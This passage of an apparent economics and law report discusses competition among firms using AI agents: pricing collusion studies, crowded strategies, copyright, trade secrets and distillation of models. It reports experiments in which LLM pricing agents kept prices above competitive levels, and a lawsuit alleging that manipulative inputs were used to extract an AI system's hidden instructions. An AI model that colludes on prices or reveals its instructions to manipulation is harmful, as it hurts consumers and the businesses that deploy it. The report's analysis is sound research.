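Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Only markets with one firm per model were significantly less profitable than the average market of identical agents. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to push prices up by charging the most, but its rivals charged a few cents less and sold more. DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

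Copying might lower these high prices. If every owner in a mixed market switched to DeepSeek because DeepSeek firms earned the most, the market would have four DeepSeek agents, which captured only 24% of the extra profit in Lee's experiment. Owners who could see other markets might choose Claude instead, because four Claude agents captured 79%. This is an extrapolation, since Lee didn't let owners switch, but it follows the same logic as the foreign kettle makers example.

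*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in model size could even help keep prices high, with the larger model setting a price and the smaller one following it. Other differences lowered prices. When one agent was less patient than the other, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%.

The rest of an agent's setup also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Prices moved towards cost when agents saw only a summary of their own profits and occasionally updated a list of probabilities for different prices. Copying a rival's model without its surrounding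 code may therefore produce a quite different market.

A shared supplier can also lead to high prices. In *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu model two sellers who take advice from the same AI, which its developer retrains on feedback from both. If the AI recommends a high price to only one seller, the other can undercut it, and the advice looks bad. If it recommends high prices to both at once, both can do well, and retraining may make such advice more common. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) suggests that a vendor's menu of ready-made pricing rules could have a similar effect by nudging sellers towards less competitive rules.

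### An advantage that disappears when everyone has it

The late-quarter buying agent lowers a firm's costs, and in the earlier calculations it did so no matter how many rivals used it. Some other agents help their owners only by taking something from rivals that don't use them.

Suppose people buy a million kettles a year whatever the ten firms do. Each firm sells 100,000 of them at a profit of $10 per kettle, so it earns $1 million. A new marketing agent costs $100,000 a year and makes a firm's kettles 20% more attractive than those of a firm without it. Sales are proportional to attractiveness, so if *k* firms have the agent, each of them sells

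1,000,000 × 1.2 / (1.2*k* + 10 − *k*) kettles.

| Firms with the agent | Profit of a firm with it | Profit of a firm without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $1,076,000 | $980,000 |
| 5 | $991,000 | $909,000 |
| 9 | $917,000 | $847,000 |
| 10 | $900,000 | – |

The first firm to adopt the agent gains $76,000. Once five firms have it, even those five earn less than they did before it existed. But each remaining firm still does better by adopting it, including the last one, whose profit rises from $847,000 to $900,000. When all ten have it, each sells 100,000 kettles again and pays the vendor $100,000 a year, for a total of $1 million.

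If one firm gave up the agent alone, its profit would fall back to $847,000, though all ten would gain if they gave it up together.

### Shared positions and the losses of August 2007

Similarity between agents can also create a risk that no owner can see by examining its own agent. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that traded shares by computer suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models ranked highly and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall in the stock market would hardly affect them. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) quotes press reports that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

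Their explanation is that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, probably because of losses elsewhere or a decision to reduce risk. The selling pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. The sellers also bought back shares they had bet against, which pushed those prices up and hurt other funds that had made the same bets.

Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $70 million to buy $80 million of shares. If the shares fall by 2%, it loses $1.6 million and has $8.4 million of its own left. If its lenders let it hold at most eight times its own money, it has to sell $11.2 million of shares to cut its holdings from $78.4 million to $67.2 million. A single fund might do this without moving the price much. Ten such funds with the same shares would have to sell $112 million, and the fall in price could force them all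 to sell again.

In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used simulations to trace the events more closely. They suggest that funds reduced their borrowing throughout July. A brief burst of selling came on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one came on 6 August, from the market's opening until about 1 p.m. From 8 August, some of the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell also pulled back, leaving fewer buyers for anyone who had to sell. Khandani and Lo inferred these events from prices and trades rather than from the funds' own records, so their account is a well-supported hypothesis.

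The funds' success had helped create the danger. According to LeCompte's *No Fire Exit at the Overcrowded Hedge Fund Party?*, a summary of the 2007 paper, returns fell steadily from 1995 to 2007 as more money went into these strategies, and the borrowing they required rose about 4.5-fold. Each fund had therefore taken on more risk to profit from increasingly crowded strategies.

The appliance makers could have a similar problem without borrowing anything. If one firm waits until the end of the quarter to buy steel and a strike then closes the mill, it can buy from a competitor. But if all ten have waited, none has steel to sell, and all ten assembly lines stop. A simulation in which only one firm buys late would not show this risk.

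### When being different pays

Crowding also gives owners a reason to choose different strategies from their rivals. Suppose the late-quarter discount on steel is 10% minus one percentage point for every firm that asks late, because suppliers become less desperate for orders. A firm that asks early always gets 4.5%, so if five firms already ask late, a sixth does better by asking early.

The first firm to ask late gets 9%. When five firms ask late, each gets 5%, still slightly better than asking early. A sixth would get only 4%, so it does better to keep asking early. The firms therefore stop converging halfway, with two strategies in use and nearly equal results.

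If the firms all copy at once, too many may switch. If nine firms see the first one's 9% discount and copy it in the same quarter, none of the ten gets a discount. Each then has a reason to return to asking early, and if they all do that, the late discount becomes attractive again. Slow or failed copying, of the kind Rivkin describes, can help by keeping some firms on a different strategy.

Identical agents may find it especially hard to split between two strategies, because with the same information and no randomness they will all make the same choice. In an experiment in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of a small open model played identically until the researchers let them choose partly at random. The appliance makers' agents could also choose at random. If each asked late with a probability of one half, five would ask late on average.

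Agents may not become different from their rivals by themselves, so owners may have to create the differences. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models stayed about as alike as before when the game rewarded them for being different, whereas people became less alike. This suggests that the models' likeness comes at least partly from a common source, since agents that had found the best answer should have changed it when the rewards changed.

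One easy way to get more varied answers is to ask for them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried telling models, for example, to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. If ten rivals all gave their agents this instruction, many of the agents might move to the same second choice.

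Owners can also choose a different model, but a different vendor is weak evidence that the model itself is really different. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a test based on file compression. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers shrink much more together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. Among 38 models, pairs that were less similar by this measure chose the same wrong answers less often, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest but appeared on all ten sets of questions.

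They also used the measure to pick groups of five models that answered by majority vote. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The test needs only the models' answers to ordinary requests, so an appliance maker could compare models from several vendors before choosing which ones should check its agent's orders.

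## How do secrecy, licences and the law change the outcome?

In most of the examples so far, the other appliance makers could copy the leader's agent once they understood why it was winning. The leader could try to prevent this by keeping the agent's instructions secret or suing anyone who took them. It could also let rivals copy the agent for a fee. These choices affect how fast an agent spreads and who earns the most from it, and economists have decades of evidence on how well they work in other industries.

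### How earlier innovators protected their gains

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost 65% as much as the original (the figure used earlier for the nine rivals) and took about 70% as long. In about half the cases, though, it cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much.

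Patents did little to stop imitators. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%. The increase was about 30% for drugs and about 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) used a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated the percentage of their innovations for which each method of protection had been effective.

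| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| The firm's own manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
| The firm's own sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Other legal means | 21% | 15% |

A better buying agent is a new process for an appliance maker. It runs inside the firm, so secrecy is a natural choice. But a company that sells AI models offers the agent as a product, so anyone with an account, including a rival, can examine how it behaves.

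Keeping a secret gets harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each of the nine other appliance makers has a 2% chance per period of discovering the leader's method or learning it from somebody. The chance that all nine still don't know it after ten periods is 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%.

### Who owns what the agent needs

The economist David Teece explained in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. An invention rarely makes money without *complementary assets*, such as factories, a sales force and a repair service. If rivals can easily copy the invention but not these assets, most of the profit tends to go to whoever owns the assets.

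One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which combines many X-ray measurements into a picture of the inside of the body. EMI, a British company better known for music recordings, introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and repairs, which EMI, unlike General Electric, was poorly placed to provide. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

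The same could happen with a buying agent. Suppose a small firm that makes 50,000 kettles a year invents one that cuts $1 from the cost of each kettle, saving the firm $50,000 a year. If a rival that makes a million kettles a year copies the agent, the rival saves $1 million. The small firm would have done better to sell the rival a licence, but the rival won't pay for one if it can copy the agent for free.

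Owners of scarce assets can capture much of the profit from a new agent, while owners of assets that anyone can rent at the going rate, such as ordinary office space, get little of it. If firms need extra storage to buy steel late in the quarter, and one landlord owns all the warehouses near their factories, the landlord can raise the rent until it takes most of the savings. The landlord would then gain the most from the new agent, despite never having used one.

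Among companies that use agents, private data and established customers are likely to be the scarce assets. A software company whose program already runs in thousands of purchasing departments can add a copied skill in its next update, while the start-up that invented the skill is still looking for buyers. Among companies that build models, know-how is also scarce. Interconnects notes that training a model on another model's outputs sometimes makes it worse, so a company needs know-how even to copy well.

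Computing power may be the scarcest resource. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), people familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases, usually about six months, could grow to a year or more if the company lost access to computing power abroad.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. If an engineer wrote the leading appliance maker's instructions, a rival that copied them word for word might infringe copyright, but one that wrote its own instructions to ask for quotes late in the quarter would not. The same distinction applies to code, so a competitor may write a different program that does the same job.

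The outputs of AI models have even less protection. Most copyright offices require a work to have a human author, and an American court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). If Claude's answers have no copyright, training another model on them isn't infringement, at least under traditional doctrine. By the same reasoning, the notes an appliance maker's agent writes about suppliers may have no copyright either, however valuable they are.

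Human-written training material is different. Ross Intelligence built a legal research tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, and trained it using Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. Ross argued that this was fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on the copy's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes this as the first American ruling on fair use in AI training.

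Ross appealed. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted...* dates the hearing to 11 June 2026, and the court had not ruled by late July. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Ross conceded that its product and Westlaw were, "at some level", the same to a user. Ross relied on an April ruling in favour of a website that republished copyrighted standards after they became part of building codes. But the copyright owner in that case had not proved that it lost business, and Thomson Reuters seemed to have better evidence.

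The final decision may have little bearing on language models. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool didn't generate text, that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than most AI developers compete with the writers who sue them. The last point would also hold for distillation, where the copier often competes directly with the company it copies. But Ross trained on human writing, unlike a company that distils Claude.

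### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. American law forbids obtaining it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation, but allows people to discover it independently or work it out by examining a product (reverse engineering). An appliance maker that infers the leader's timing from market prices therefore doesn't break this law.

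Taking files is much riskier. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, who while working at Google had taken confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) describes this as the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

Hiring a rival's staff is usually legal, even if they know how the rival works. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) quotes Lin as finding no allegation that OpenAI had induced the former xAI employees to steal secrets, or that they had used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports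 that Lin dismissed xAI's amended suit on 15 June without letting xAI amend it further. Lin wrote that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal.

The rulings leave rivals a lot of room to copy each other's agents. An engineer who moves from one appliance maker to another can't take the agent's files but can usually build a similar agent from general skill and experience.

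The hardest case is a secret that the product itself may reveal. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of manipulative inputs to make the system disclose its standing instructions. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway replied that it had seen nothing that wasn't public, because questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

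Both positions have some support. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare hidden instructions with source code, which can remain a trade secret even though anyone can buy the finished program. But users can sometimes get an AI system's instructions just by asking it, which doesn't work for the source code of ordinary software. If asking is enough, a court might decide that the owner hadn't kept the instructions secret. The alleged use of stolen credentials helps OpenEvidence, because someone who has to pose as a doctor to get access has not simply used a public interface.

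The court never ruled on OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing. OpenEvidence kept the right to pursue its claims and planned to do so in the Doximity case. Soon afterward, it settled a third suit, against Veracity Health. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the remaining case. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that in late November two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to harass its competitors.

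### Patents and contracts

A patent covers a method however someone implements it, so it could protect a strategy as well as the files that carry it out, but few strategies of this kind qualify. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the American appeals court for patent cases ruled that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable unless the machine learning itself improves. An agent that finds a better time to buy steel would probably fail this test.

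Patents are also slow and public. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant it, and many leads in AI last less than 18 months.

Most AI developers rely on contracts. A vendor can make customers promise not to train competing models on its outputs, even if it has no copyright in those outputs. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a customer posts the model's answers online, a stranger can train on them without breaching the contract. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that many such terms may be hard to enforce, because the companies probably own no copyright in their models' weights or outputs.

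| Part of the configuration | Main legal protection | What a rival may usually do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and code | Copyright if people wrote them; trade secrecy | Write its own version |
| Model weights | Trade secrecy; licence terms | Train its own model |
| Model outputs | Contract | Use outputs from people it has no contract with |
| Notes and private data | Trade secrecy | Collect its own |
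| Visible strategy | Almost none | Adopt it |

The law therefore protects a configuration much better than the strategy it produces. It can delay exact copying but does little to stop rivals from acting the same way by other means.

### Does distillation break any law besides a contract?

Lawyers disagree about distillation because it lies between taking a file and imitating behaviour. The copier takes no files but needs the vendor's model to answer a great many questions.

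Karim compares this to a student who attends every lecture by a brilliant professor, takes careful notes and later teaches a condensed course. The student learned from the professor without stealing anything. The comparison is weaker if the student enrolled under 24,000 false names and was admitted only on condition of not teaching a rival course.

The best argument that such a campaign breaks trade secret law is that it could let the copier recreate its competitor's training data. Toner says this could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. A useful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a company used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. An appeals court ruled that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. But the quotes came from a database that the owner kept secret as a whole.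 A model produces a new answer to each question, so it isn't obvious that its answers are pieces of a hidden database in the same sense.

Computer fraud is another possible charge. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to use a computer system don't break the main federal hacking law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. This ruling probably protects a paying customer who breaks a vendor's terms. A company that returns under a false identity after the vendor has blocked it is in a weaker position.

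In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry rejects the accusations and calls them "without legal basis". The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the American government's own position lends the claim some support. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House, in a memorandum, found existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against large-scale extraction. Laws can be inadequate because the culprits are abroad and out of reach, though, so the finding isn't an admission that their conduct is legal.

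The method of access therefore seems to matter more than the distillation. A customer who distils a model under a real name and pays the normal price has probably broken only a contract. If the customer uses a false identity or stolen credentials, or evades blocks, the vendor has further claims, though it would still have to prove them against a company that may have no American office.

### Technical defences and their costs

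AI developers can act faster on their own than through the courts. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new measures limiting access to Claude's reasoning had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of that reasoning.

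The two ends of that range are far apart. If a campaign had collected 100 million exchanges, a 90% cut would leave 10 million, which could still be very useful, while a 99% cut would leave one million. The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising distillers, so it would miss any that have become better at passing as ordinary customers.

The Business Times reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next main model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had fallen behind, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. This source is anonymous, and a large new model can be late for many reasons. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model, and said that a new design let it perform as well as models about three to four times its size. If so, a company that can copy less may find other ways to make progress.

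These defences also burden honest customers. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, says that Anthropic now restricts how users can alter earlier parts of a conversation. Some customers may have had good reasons to make such changes. Limits on seeing an agent's reasoning can also make it harder for owners to check its work. If an appliance maker's agent agrees to an unusually high price for motors, the company's managers may want to know how it reached that decision.

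Toner warns that attempts to block distillation will also flag legitimate activity. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a vendor's system catches 95% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. Out of 100,000 accounts, the system flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are honest. A vendor that closed every flagged account would lose customers to its rivals. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend making answers less useful to suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected firm might then get worse advice without knowing it.

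### What the American and Chinese governments want

The White House memorandum treats foreign distillation as a threat to national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would create a public list of companies that extract American models' abilities. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal for federal guidance on defending against distillation.

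According to 何, critics of the first bill say that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Companies write these private contracts differently and can change them at any time, so a vendor could in effect decide what the government punishes. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names. Publishing the evidence seems a sensible safeguard, since much of it would come from the accused companies' competitors.

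The US government has been slower to punish anyone. A panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations on it. But Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the administration had delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou found that by mid-October the administration still hadn't listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation.

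The US government has instead tightened control over computing power. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule on sales of AI chips to data centres abroad, which took effect on 19 November. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. In Teece's terms, the government has stopped trying to keep the invention itself from spreading and is restricting a complementary asset that copiers need.

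In September, before the chip rule, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of threatening sanctions over distillation to preserve an American monopoly in computing power and data. The ministry says that China's open models are available to companies everywhere, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling them. It has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies over distillation, but it also wants talks.

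Governments usually want strong protection when their companies lead the market and freedom to copy when their companies are behind, so a country may change its policy as its companies catch up or fall back. The United States gave foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and for decades before that American publishers reprinted British novels without paying for them.

### Secrecy, free copying and licences compared

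If a configuration stays secret, its first owner grows faster for years, and the configuration becomes common because that owner grows. When rivals can copy it freely, the strategy spreads to every firm, but the first owner soon stops gaining market share. The remaining gains depend on complementary assets and on whether competition forces the firms to pass their savings on to customers.

Licensing spreads the strategy as widely as copying does, while its owner collects fees. In the earlier example, the first appliance maker did better by licensing its agent to its nine rivals for 5% of their capital per period than by keeping it secret for ten periods. But the company that licenses out an AI model is usually a vendor that doesn't make appliances.

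Suppose all ten appliance makers start with 100 units of capital and rent the new agent from such a vendor from the beginning. The agent raises their return from 10% to 20% per period. The vendor starts with no capital, has no costs, and keeps the fees.

| Fee per period | Each firm's capital after ten periods | Vendor's total fees |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of capital | 569 | 247 |
| 5% of capital | 405 | 1,015 |
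| 10% of capital | 259 | 1,594 |

With a 5% fee, the vendor ends up with two and a half times as much capital as any of its customers. Each appliance maker still has exactly a tenth of the industry's capital, so a comparison of appliance makers alone would show no change. With a 10% fee, the appliance makers are no better off than if the agent had never existed.

The vendor's costs would reduce its profits, and real customers would refuse a fee that took the whole benefit. Competition between vendors is the main limit on the fee. If a second company offers an equally good agent for 1%, the first must lower its price or lose its customers.

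The rules on distillation affect the ten appliance makers by changing what they pay for the leading model. Its vendor can keep charging high fees if competitors can't copy the model, but if they can, prices fall and the appliance makers keep more of the gain. Protecting model developers from copying therefore makes it more likely that a common supplier will grow richer than all its customers.

A real firm would probably use several of these arrangements at once. An appliance maker might rent its model, take some skills from a public library, and keep its notes on suppliers secret. The rented and public parts can spread to every firm, but the secret notes help only their owner grow, so a firm that wants to stay ahead should work on the parts its rivals can't get.

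### The case for protection and the case for openness

The usual argument for protection is that nobody will pay for discoveries that everyone else can use for free. A sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies, and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

In the ten-firm example, the first firm could spend up to 23 of its 100 units on the discovery and make up for it with a three-period lead. If better defences double the lead to six periods, the firm can spend up to 41, so some discoveries that cost between 23 and 41 units would become worth making.

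Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's results suggest caution about how much legal protection encourages innovation. Firms said they would have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patents, and more than three quarters of those outside the drug industry. AI developers have also kept spending billions on new models while followers were only months behind. But they may be counting on longer leads in the future, and investors could lose patience if those leads never come.

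Protection may also help to keep dangerous abilities under control. If distilled models lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic fears, people could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a good reason to protect such abilities, but a weaker one to protect an agent that negotiates over steel. Unlike secrecy or free copying, a licence lets a vendor require safeguards and cut off customers who remove them.

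Supporters of openness argue that secrecy and exclusive licences concentrate wealth and power, either in the firm with the best agent or in the vendor that supplies everyone. Openness also lets outsiders look for faults, as researchers did when they used open models to study hidden traits in distilled copies. But once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back, even if someone later finds a dangerous ability in it.

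Toner argues that developers can protect commercial secrets without hiding everything. The information that governments and the public most need includes the results of safety tests, the goals developers train their models to pursue, and how far AI is already automating AI research. Little of this would help a competitor build a better model. Developers could give the more sensitive parts to the government alone, or let independent auditors examine them at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, an appliance maker could let an auditor check whether its buying agent lies to suppliers, while keeping the timing of its quote requests secret from rivals.
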